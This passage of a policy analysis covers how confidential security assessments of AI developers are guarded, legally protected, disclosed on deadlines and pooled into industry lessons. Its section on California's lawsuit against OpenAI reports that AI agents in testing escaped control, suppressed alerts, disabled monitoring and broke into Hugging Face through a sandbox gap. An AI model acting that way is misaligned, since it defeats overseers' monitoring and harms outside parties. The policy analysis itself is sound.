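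Consent also works better among airlines because an airline that won't show its report to a partner may lose the partnership. An AI developer risks less by refusing to show its report to a business that depends on its model, because that business has few alternatives.

### Controls on reading and copying

The simplest control is a list of named readers, with an end date for each person's access. A list of departments is not enough, because departments grow and people change jobs. In the invented example, two hundred people could open the script containing the password, and probably nobody had decided that all of them should.

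A reading room keeps people from taking copies away. Readers use a machine with no network connection or printer, and leave their phones outside. They can still remember the most useful points, such as "the old storage system has no alarm", but few could memorise eighty pages of network details.

Repairs are a weak point in this arrangement. Engineers can't make repairs from memory, so someone will copy the findings into the company's ordinary task tracker, where hundreds of people may be able to read them even though the report itself stays in the reading room. The security team needs to restrict access to those tasks as tightly as access to the report, or word them so that they describe the repair and not how an attacker could get in (for example, "replace this account's password by Friday").

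Access logs record who opened the report and when. They discourage casual snooping and narrow the list of suspects after a leak, if someone outside the group of readers checks them. Marking each reader's copy with small differences in wording or spacing can narrow the list further, because a leaked page can then reveal whose copy it came from. This would help with the fifteen suspects only if the leaked text turns up, and the developer may never see what a spy stole. A spy can also remove the marks by retyping the findings.

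Encrypting the report with a split key protects it from a thief who gets into only one organisation. The developer might hold one part of the key and the assessor the other, so that neither can open the report alone. However, either can lock the other out by refusing to cooperate or by losing its part.

A custodian with reports from several firms can also store the findings under code numbers and keep the firms' names somewhere else. A thief who steals the findings then doesn't know whom to attack. This works well with 3,300 chemical sites but poorly with five AI developers, because a description of the chips or the cloud provider could identify the firm. Keeping identifying details out of the records can also make it harder to warn those affected by a theft. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it screened for terrorist ties, so after the break-in it had to ask their employers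 to notify them.

Release after remediation means that wider groups of readers get the information only once it is much less useful to an attacker. The software company GitLab publishes flaws in its own products after it has released a repair and waited 90 days, according to its *HackerOne Process*. An AI developer could delay sharing lessons with the sector in the same way, but it would also need a final deadline. Otherwise, a developer that never repaired the weakness would keep everyone else from hearing about it.

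Destruction dates limit how long the risk lasts. The evidence for a finding is useful until the assessors return and confirm the repair. After that, the developer can delete the passwords, screenshots and attack steps, and keep a one-line record of the problem and when it was fixed. It has to delete the backups too, but a lawsuit or regulation may prevent it from deleting any of this material.

The last control limits what readers may do after they have seen the report. When competitors negotiate a merger, they often let a small "clean team" study both companies' secrets, on condition that its members stay away from competing work for an agreed period. Brundage and colleagues suggest something close to this for AI audits, in which only part of the audit team would see some material, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Members of a clean team for a security visit would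 agree not to build models or design defences for a rival during a set period, such as a year.

A stricter rule might also forbid the assessors to assess another developer that year. If each visit took six people and five developers had one visit a year, the industry would need thirty qualified assessors, which may be more than it has. Assessors would also be slower to notice a weakness that all the developers shared, because nobody would see two developers' defences in the same year. The narrower ban on competing work is probably enough, because an assessor who has seen one developer's alarms is more likely to help the next developer than to harm the first.

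Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. A regulator could question a model running on the developer's own machine without seeing the report. But the developer would control both the model and the document, and the regulator could not tell what was missing from the answers. At the least, an assessor who knows the full report should check them.

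### A developer that would rather lose the report

A developer with the only copy of the report can suppress it. Managers could delete the report after a theft, soften the worst finding before the board sees it, or deny that anyone warned them. The assessors would have no document to prove what they wrote. INPO could hardly have drawn up its table of Peach Bottom's recurring problems if the utility had held the only record.

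The cheapest protection against later changes to the report is a digital fingerprint. On the day the assessors deliver the report, they run the file through a standard mathematical function that turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the report would change the string, and nobody can reconstruct the report from it. The assessors and the developer sign this fingerprint and give it to a trustee. If the developer later shows a version of the report to its board or a court, anyone can calculate that version's fingerprint and check it against the one the trustee holds.

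A thief who stole the fingerprint would learn almost nothing if the assessors had added random characters to the file before making it. Without those characters, the thief could guess the text of a short or predictable document and test each guess until one matched. The assessors can also make a separate fingerprint for each finding. The developer could then show a regulator the finding about the missing alarm, and prove that nobody had altered it, without revealing the others.

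A fingerprint can show that a report was edited, but it can't restore one that was deleted. It would prove that the report had existed, which would embarrass a developer that could no longer produce it, but it wouldn't reveal what the assessors had found. To preserve the findings, someone outside the company needs to hold a sealed second copy, meaning an encrypted file that the holder cannot open alone.

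Dividing the key into three shares, any two of which open the file, would work better than splitting it between the developer and the assessor. The developer, the assessor and the trustee each get one share, and the trustee also stores the file. If the developer refuses to use its share, the assessor and trustee can open the file together, but neither can open it alone. A two-way split would not solve the problem, because the developer could refuse to use its part.

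The risk from this extra copy is small. If each of the three has an independent 1% yearly chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that at least two lose theirs within three years is about 0.26%, compared with an 8.6% chance of a leak from three ordinary copies. The thief would also need the encrypted file. These figures assume that the losses are independent, so the three should not keep their shares with the same cloud provider. On the destruction date, any two of them can make the file unreadable by deleting their shares, even if a forgotten backup of it survives.

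Agreeing on when to open the file is harder. The condition could be that the developer has missed the repair date for a critical finding by 60 days, or that it publicly disputes what the assessors found. A vaguer condition, such as "if there is a serious concern", would invite an argument just when someone needs to read the file. The first reader could be a committee of the board, as in Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI, followed by a regulator if the committee does nothing.

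A developer's lawyers may object to a sealed copy because it also preserves evidence against the company. In the earlier worked example, the developer gained $15 million by joining under better custody, so it would not join if a sealed copy added more than $15 million in expected legal harm. A developer that refuses a sealed copy might still accept a fingerprint, which carries much less legal risk. The assessors could then ask for a sealed copy of only the critical findings, which a company would have the most reason to hide.

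## Legal protection of the report, and when secrecy should end

A reading room and a split key can help protect the assessment report from theft, but not from legal demands. If a US government agency holds a copy, anyone can ask for it under public-records law. People who sue the developer can demand it as evidence, and a regulator may be able to order the developer to hand it over. Different rules govern each of these demands, so a report that is exempt from public-records requests may still have to be produced in a lawsuit.

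### Reports in an agency's files

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request records from US federal agencies. Its fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information from outside the agency that is "privileged or confidential". Congress never defined "confidential", and one of the main cases about its meaning concerned INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body.

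In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for a series of INPO's safety reports. The reports were part of the system INPO uses to share lessons from events at nuclear plants, and they relied on candid comments from plant staff. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

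The case took eight years. Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential only if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC struggled to prove the first point, partly because it could legally demand such information anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that the trial court sided with the agency twice and appeal panels disagreed twice. The full appeals court then reheard the case and ruled for secrecy by seven votes to four.

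The majority kept the 1974 test for information that a company has to supply, but set an easier one for information that a company volunteers. Volunteered information is protected if the company would customarily keep such material from the public. INPO's reports met this easier test even though the NRC had the power to demand them, because it hadn't used that power.

In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in a case involving Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper. The paper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. A trial judge found that publishing the figures might do the shops some competitive harm, but not "substantial" harm, and ordered the department to release them. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

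In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court rejected the "substantial competitive harm" test. It also saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory reports, so a developer that has to file a report can now also use the definition that is easier to meet.

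The Court didn't decide whether the government must have promised to keep the information private. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to look for such a promise anyway, and accepts one implied by, for example, a long history of keeping similar records private. A developer that can get a written promise before it hands anything over would be unwise to rely on an implied one. The promise also matters because the exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but doesn't by itself require it to.

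Protection has shrunk a little since then, because a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold a record only if it can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. For business information, the Second Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, held that someone must still show competitive harm, though not substantial harm, as Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* explains. A May 2026 ruling illustrates this in a case where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had withheld records of its dealings with two industry groups. According to Blutstein (2026), in *Court opinions issued May 8, 2026*, another appeals court let the agency withhold membership lists and legal updates, but not purely logistical documents, because it had described no commercial harm from releasing those.

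A finding about a stray copy of model weights would probably pass this test easily, since a theft would seriously harm the developer, but the timetable of the visit might not. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay on the aftermath of the Supreme Court's 2019 decision, argues that the decision made it easier for companies to hide damaging information, and welcomes two later rulings that interpret the exemption more narrowly. That complaint has some force here too, because an agency could use the same exemption to withhold a report that is mainly embarrassing, provided the developer could point to some commercial harm.

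The surest way to protect a report is for the agency never to have a copy. NRC staff read INPO's results at the plant and don't take a copy away, so a campaign group can request nothing from the NRC except perhaps the staff's own notes.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Unlike FOIA's exemption, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 limits officials' use of a report against the company that supplied it. A company can voluntarily give the government information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a written statement asking for protection. If the information qualifies, it becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, under a programme that CISA runs.

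The law suits assessment reports in one respect, because its definition expressly includes past vulnerability assessments and security test results. Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to protected information. If the company submitted it in good faith, no government body or private plaintiff may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Prosecutors can still use it in criminal cases, and Congress can see it. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

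These protections cover the government's copy of the report. A plaintiff can still ask the developer for the developer's copy, because the law doesn't restrict information that people obtain independently. A developer therefore can't keep a bad report out of future lawsuits by sending it to CISA. A report that an agency used its legal powers to get isn't protected either, because the company must have volunteered the information.

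It is unclear whether an AI developer could claim the protection. The law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. The government recognises information technology as one of the sectors, and a developer whose models run in banks and hospitals could argue that an outage would be serious enough. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original working, so findings about sabotage of a data centre fit the definition better than findings about theft, although theft may be the greater danger. A developer should ask CISA for a decision before submitting anything, and should weigh the protection against the risk of storing another copy of the report at an agency that suffered a break-in in 2024.

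### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the narrower purpose of protecting companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or with the government. Companies do not lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection by sharing, the public can't get the information through records requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, which would otherwise be a concern for a small group of competitors meeting to compare their defences.

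The act counts a security vulnerability as a threat indicator, so a developer could probably share a single finding under it, such as a flaw in a widely used storage product. A whole assessment report fits the act poorly, since much of it concerns staff, habits and management. The act protects a company for sharing what it knows about a weakness, but does not excuse it for leaving the weakness open.

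The act expired as scheduled on 30 September 2025, ten years after it passed, during a government shutdown. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then let it lapse again. On 3 February, Congress renewed it retroactively through the end of September (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026.

The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the act in force through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, the senator who blocked the quick renewal of the chemical-site programme, has also held up a long-term renewal of this act and wants it to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law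 through December* (2026). A company that shared information during the act's second lapse turned out to be covered, but it couldn't have known that at the time. Any agreement between AI developers that depends on the act therefore needs a clause for periods when the act has lapsed.

### Why a lawyer's name on the cover may not help

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers can withhold confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and documents prepared because of expected litigation. A developer might therefore have its law firm hire the assessors and receive the report, hoping that a court will treat the report as legal work.

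Capital One, an American bank, tried something similar after a hacker took the data of about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to respond to incidents. Its law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work on the same terms, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report.

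In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The likelihood of a lawsuit wasn't enough to protect the report. The bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuit had been expected, and it couldn't. Capital One had first paid for the work from a budget it classed as "business critical", not legal. It had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for ordinary business reasons.

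A report from a voluntary assessment has a weaker claim to legal protection than Mandiant's report. The assessors arrive before anyone has sued, and the stated purpose of their visit is to find and fix weaknesses. Any document that engineers can use to make repairs is a business document. A developer's lawyers could write a separate analysis of its legal risks, which a court would be much more likely to protect. But if they tried to protect the technical report the same way by keeping it from the engineers, the visit would lose most of its value.

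If the other side in a lawsuit obtains the report, a judge can keep it from the public with a protective order that limits it to the lawyers and their experts. Those people still need copies, and in the earlier example, adding two law firms and two experts to the three holders raises the three-year risk of a leak from 8.6% to 19%. A developer would benefit from asking the judge to require these people to read the most dangerous passages on its premises.

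### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tests its models and that its testing is a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

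The suit doesn't involve an outside security assessment, but it shows how a company's records can become evidence, even when the company publishes its failings for good reasons. The attorney general's most striking figure, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from OpenAI itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's technical and independent reports as signs of good faith.

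An assessment report would matter most in deciding whether the break-in was foreseeable. California argues that it was, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If assessors had told OpenAI in May that the sandbox had a way out to the internet, and the company had done nothing, their report would be about the best evidence the state could have. If OpenAI had instead closed the gap within a week and the agents had found another, the report would help the defence.

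This gives developers little reason to avoid assessments, because ignorance wouldn't have kept OpenAI out of court. The attorney general's office says other organisations discovered some of the incidents themselves. The state also treats poor monitoring as part of the wrongdoing, so not knowing about a weakness isn't much of a defence.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger total, but an order to change how OpenAI trains and tests models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

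The attorney general had started with subpoenas, which are legal demands for information. One was part of an inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks", according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A demand that broad could easily cover an assessment report, which lists cybersecurity risks, and redactions that an assessor agreed to in a contract don't bind an attorney general. In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state complains that OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

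In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery could produce a more complete account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. Such a demand can override the agreed date for destroying an assessment report, so that its most dangerous version still exists years after the repairs.

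No court has ruled on any of California's claims. If OpenAI wins or settles early, other developers will learn less about what a judge would do with their records, though they have already seen what an attorney general will ask for.

### What AI laws keep confidential

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a description of how they manage serious risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A similar rule would suit attestations, since readers would at least learn that something is missing.

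Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. SB 53 exempts those reports from California's public-records law, along with developers' summaries of the risks from using models internally and certain reports from employees. It doesn't exempt voluntary assessments by outsiders, so a developer that gave one to a state agency would need another exemption to keep it out of public records. The reporting requirement also has a large gap, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report a theft, let alone a stray copy that nobody has stolen yet.

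The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties and grants broader powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can demand documents to check that they do, and an outside assessment of a developer's security is an obvious one to request. If a developer ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

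Article 78 of the act requires officials to respect trade secrets and confidential business information, ask only for what is strictly necessary to do their job, protect what they receive with adequate security and delete it once they no longer need it. But the article gives a developer no right to refuse a request, and it doesn't stop the Commission from using a report to impose a fine.

### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

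These rules determine who can obtain a report, but not how long a developer deserves secrecy if it does nothing about the findings. American law does set a limit on secrecy for the firms that audit public companies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals, inspects audit firms and publishes part of each inspection report. The published part describes audits that went wrong but doesn't name the clients. The other part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises its staff. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, those criticisms stay private if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise the board can publish them.

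This gives a firm a reason to fix its problems that doesn't depend on fines. It also makes candour easier, because a firm that means to improve can discuss its failings with inspectors and expect nobody else to read about them. The board does not require a complete fix within the year and can accept solid progress on a problem that takes longer.

Under this rule, though, criticisms can stay secret well beyond the 12 months. The board criticized the quality controls of Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, in a May 2008 report but did not publish those criticisms until October 2011. Investors who relied on Deloitte's audits had to wait more than three years to see them. A scheme for AI developers could produce the same delay if it copied the 12 months and then allowed a long argument about whether the repairs were good enough.

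### What Silicon Valley Bank's depositors couldn't read

Banking supervision has no deadline for ending secrecy. Federal Reserve examiners write up a bank's weaknesses as formal findings, which the bank may not publish without permission. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The public learned this only when the Federal Reserve later released a review of its own supervision, along with many of the confidential documents.

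Bank supervisors have a good reason to keep their findings secret. If depositors read that a bank manages its cash badly, they may all withdraw their money at once and cause the failure that the finding was supposed to prevent. Frightened customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Publishing the findings earlier might only have started the run sooner, though perhaps when the bank was smaller.

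Some of the bank's problems were public. Its published accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity, so anyone could have worked out that it would be in trouble if it had to sell them. Secrecy kept outsiders from seeing that supervisors had been warning the bank about its management for more than a year, and that the bank had been slow to respond.

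The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. INPO's president, who had far less legal power, had the same trouble at Peach Bottom. An inspector and the organization it inspects can easily agree to extend a missed deadline when no one else knows about it.

### An unfixed weakness at an AI developer

Suppose the developer in the invented example deletes the stray copy in March but never finishes searching for others. The public would hear about this only after a theft, if at all, under the banking rule. The auditors' rule would allow the assessors to publish the finding the following March.

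Publishing a criticism of an audit firm's training embarrasses the firm without helping anyone steal from it. But publishing a security weakness shows capable thieves where to look, so the threat of publication is useful only if nobody has to carry it out.

The trade-off can be roughly estimated from the earlier worked example, in which repairs removed four percentage points of yearly risk, each worth $50 million to the developer and everyone else combined. If a threat to publish makes the developer finish the repairs after three months instead of twelve, it removes three points of risk, worth $150 million. If the threat works only half the time, its average benefit is $75 million. Because the assessors publish the details the other half of the time, the threat does more harm than good if publication adds more than three points to the chance of theft. A working description of how to reach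 the weights could easily add that much.

Assessors can avoid most of this harm by disclosing that a repair is overdue and keeping the details confidential. A notice that a developer has left a critical finding unrepaired 90 days past the agreed date would worry customers and give legislators something to ask about. It would be of little use to thieves, because any competent thief already assumes that the company has a weakness somewhere.

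A workable agreement would have the assessors inform more people in stages. Mitch and colleagues would allow about 30 days for critical failures, which is a reasonable starting point. If the developer misses the agreed date, the assessors tell a committee of its board. After another 60 days, they tell a regulator, if there is one with the power to act, and let its staff read the finding on site. After 90 days, they put the notice in a public registry. The details stay confidential until the developer has made the repair, however long that takes.

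In a voluntary scheme, the assessors would decide on their return visit whether a repair is good enough, as the auditors' overseer does for audit firms. A developer that refuses to let them return should count as not having made the repair, because otherwise it could keep a finding private simply by refusing the visit.

Some weaknesses take longer than 90 days to fix, particularly those that require new hardware or a rebuilt data centre. The assessors could extend the deadline if the developer adds temporary protection, such as an alarm on the exposed storage and a guard who responds to it. They should record the reason for each extension, because a long series of extensions could leave problems unresolved, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings.

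Developers' lawyers will dislike the public notice more than any other stage. Plaintiffs would learn from it that a report exists and roughly when the company learned of the problem, and after the Capital One decision they would have a fair chance of getting the report. Some developers would decline to join because of this risk, but it falls almost entirely on companies that expect to miss their repair deadlines. A developer that plans to make its repairs gives up little by agreeing to the deadline in advance, so a refusal would suggest to the assessors, before they arrive, that the developer may expect to miss it.

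## Turning one developer's weaknesses into lessons for all

A developer that deletes a stray copy of its model weights fixes the problem only for itself. Engineers at other developers also copy weights to speed up experiments, and some have probably forgotten a copy too. Those developers can't read the first developer's report, so somebody has to write up the lesson for the whole sector.

### From a finding to a lesson

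The first step is to collect findings from several visits, which doesn't require pooling the full reports. Before leaving a developer's offices, the assessors can write two or three sentences about each weakness and its cause, and send only those to whoever compiles the lessons, which could be an industry association, a trustee or a government agency.

The hub then groups the findings by cause. Suppose one developer had the stray copy, another had left old weights in a cloud backup, and a third had weights in a former contractor's workspace. The storage systems differ, but in each case nobody kept track of copies after a project ended. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), British regulators' yearly summary of tests on banks and other financial firms, encourages firms to look for such causes because a quick repair often leaves them in place. A lesson about the cause can also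 help a developer whose forgotten copy is somewhere the assessors didn't think to look.

Next, the hub removes anything that could identify the developer, including its name, the eight months the copy went unnoticed, the two hundred people who could open the script, and the make of the storage system. It keeps the instructions for finding the problem, such as comparing the list of places that hold weights with the network's traffic records. Sometimes the useful detail also identifies the developer, for example when a weakness affects a chip that only one developer uses. The hub can then warn the chip's maker and send nothing to the other developers.

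The assessed developer checks the draft, because its engineers can best judge which harmless-looking details would identify it. It should have a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to correct errors and point out those details, but it shouldn't be able to block the lesson. Mitch and colleagues would share anonymised findings from government red teams only with the developer's consent. That is reasonable, but a developer asked after the visit may refuse if the finding is embarrassing. The hub can avoid this by getting consent when the developer joins.

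The hub then waits until the repair is done or a final deadline passes, then releases the lesson to its members or to everyone. Later it asks who acted on the lesson. INPO's evaluators check this on their next visit to a nuclear plant. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar exchange in which AI developers investigate a government warning and report back even if they find nothing. Without those negative reports, the hub can't distinguish a developer that looked and found nothing from one that never looked.

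### Two lists that name nobody

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA both send teams to test other organisations' networks. In October 2023, they published the ten most common configuration mistakes their staff had found (NSA and CISA, 2023). By then, CISA's teams alone had assessed more than 1,000 separate parts of networks. The networks the two agencies tested belonged to the military, civilian agencies, state and local governments, and private companies.

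Several of the ten would be familiar to the developer in the invented example, including poor handling of passwords, weak access limits on shared files, and too little monitoring inside the network. The agencies also describe service accounts with more access than they need. Although the list was not written for AI companies, a developer that had worked through it in 2023 might have removed the password from the script and set the missing alarm. Only the advice to search for stray copies of weights would have to come from visits to AI developers.

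The agencies explain the mistakes in enough detail for an engineer to act on them. For example, they warn that office printers often keep their factory passwords while storing logins for powerful network accounts, so an intruder can go from a printer to the rest of the network. They advise software makers as well as network defenders, since a maker that stops shipping default passwords fixes the problem for all its customers.

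They don't name the organisations they tested, rank the ten mistakes or say how common each was. Many of the tests were on networks running Microsoft Windows, and the advice mostly concerns Microsoft's products. A developer whose training cluster runs on other software would have to work out which parts apply.

The Bank of England's summary draws on a much smaller group, 13 CBEST assessments from 2025, and sorts the weaknesses into five areas: infrastructure and data, access, detection and response, network design, and staff awareness. The findings include staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and some help desks doing little to check who was calling.

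The regulators also counted 469 successful attack tactics across the 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. But they don't report how many firms had each weakness, how the 469 were distributed, or how many attempts failed. A bank can use the findings as a list of things to check, but it can't tell whether its own results are better or worse than average.

It is also hard to tell whether the summaries change anything. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic precautions, and testers were still finding unpatched systems and exposed passwords in 2025. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that the firms had access to public databases of known software flaws but still hadn't fixed them all. Firms may be ignoring the lessons, the regulators may have tested different firms each year, or skilled testers may always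 find a neglected system in a large bank. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many firms had each weakness.

A hub for AI developers could avoid this problem by publishing how many developers ran a check but not how many found something. The public would learn from a statement like "All six have searched for stray copies" that developers had applied the lesson, while a thief would learn very little.

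### Six developers are too few to hide among

CISA could publish a detailed account of its eight-month test of an unnamed federal agency because many agencies could fit the description. Only a handful of companies could fit a similar account of a frontier developer, and former employees could probably identify the right one from the description of its network.

One common safeguard is to release a lesson only when several organisations share the weakness. Suppose each of six developers independently has a 30% chance of having a particular weakness, and the hub releases the lesson only if at least three have it.

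The chance that none of the six developers has the weakness is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 11.8%, so the chance that at least one does is 88.2%. The chance that at least three do is 25.6%. The hub would therefore release about 29% (25.6/88.2) of the weaknesses that assessors found at one or more developers and hold back the other 71%.

| Developers | Chance that each has the weakness | Released if at least two share it | Released if at least three share it |
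|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 66% | 29% |
| 6 | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| 13 | 30% | 95% | 81% |
| 13 | 10% | 51% | 18% |

With 13 firms, the number in the 2025 CBEST summary, the same rule would release 81%. In a small industry, the rule works worst for rare weaknesses, which other developers are also least likely to have thought of.

The independence assumption probably makes the result too pessimistic. Developers buy from the same suppliers and hire one another's engineers, so they are likely to share more weaknesses than they would by chance. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that assessors have visited all six developers and missed nothing. If only two have joined, nothing can be released under a rule that requires three.

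Sharing lessons is useful because assessors miss things, some developers refuse visits, and a developer without a stray copy today may create one next month. If assessors had visited every developer and missed nothing, withholding the lessons would do little immediate harm, because each developer with the weakness would already have read about it in its own report.

The rule also protects developers less than it seems to. A thief who knows the rule can infer from a published lesson that at least half the industry had the weakness. In the example, the chance that any given developer had it rises from 30% to 55%. If the hub released a lesson whenever at least one developer had the weakness, the chance would rise only to 34%. Requiring three makes it harder to trace a lesson back to one visit, but it also lets a thief infer that the weakness is common. That matters much less if everyone has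 made the repair before the lesson is published, and early repair protects developers better than the threshold does.

### Warning the other developers directly

Because the industry is small, the hub can phone the other five heads of security and tell them to run a particular search this week, without waiting for two more developers to make the same mistake.

Recipients would know that the warning might have come from a visit to a rival. With five possible sources, each recipient has a one in five chance of guessing the right one, or better if it knows something about how the others work. The hub can make guessing harder by sending only the check and mixing in checks based on published research and public incidents. A request to search for stray copies would then not prove that any developer had one.

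Speed is the main reason to accept this risk. Suppose the assessed developer has already fixed the weakness, each of the other five has a 30% chance of sharing it, and each needs 14 days to fix it after learning of it. On average, 1.5 developers are exposed. If the hub waits 90 days and then publishes, they are exposed for 104 days each, or 156 developer-days in total. If it warns them directly on the first day, the total is 21 developer-days.

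Publishing on the first day would also bring the total down to 21, but thieves would read the lesson at the same time as defenders. In this example, immediate publication is better than waiting only if it makes a theft on any exposed day less than about seven times as likely. That is plausible for a mistake like a default password, which attackers already look for. It is much less plausible for a new way for AI agents to escape a sandbox, since attackers may not know about it.

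The hub can therefore decide what to publish by asking whether attackers already know the method. Most of the mistakes that NSA and CISA listed are well known to attackers, and the agencies marked the list so that anyone can share it. For a new method, the hub can warn the six developers first, then the cloud companies and smaller AI developers that might have the same weakness, and publish once most of them have made repairs. Smaller developers would be exposed for longer, which is a real drawback, but a warning sent to hundreds of companies would probably reach attackers too. If each recipient has the 1% yearly leak risk assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 5% with five recipients and 70% with 120.

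Direct warnings can also become too frequent. Mitch and colleagues caution that a security team with more information than it can process may miss what it needs to stop an attack. If a hub sent forty checks a month, soon nobody would run them, so it should send few and mark the urgent ones.

### What AI developers have so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to such a hub among frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in March 2025 it announced what it called a first-of-its-kind information-sharing agreement. Mitch and colleagues describe the Forum as a place where AI firms share information about vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities.

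Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members have exchanged, because a confidential channel looks the same from outside whether it works well or nobody uses it. The Forum's public work does show that competitors can write useful documents together. The Frontier Model Forum explains that its report on outside assessments of models describes practices that "various" members use or are considering, without attributing them to particular companies. The report pools what companies do well, but not the weaknesses assessors found.

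In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on each of four questions, including how much it adds to what an attacker could already do and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

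The scale doesn't cover stolen weights or weak passwords, but security assessors need something like it. If one assessor rates a stray copy of the weights critical and another rates it moderate, the hub can't decide which warning to send first.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a separate body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be modelled on the centres through which companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare exchange warnings. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. There has been no clear public sign of a launch since. A different organisation had already taken the name in October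 2025, as EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced.

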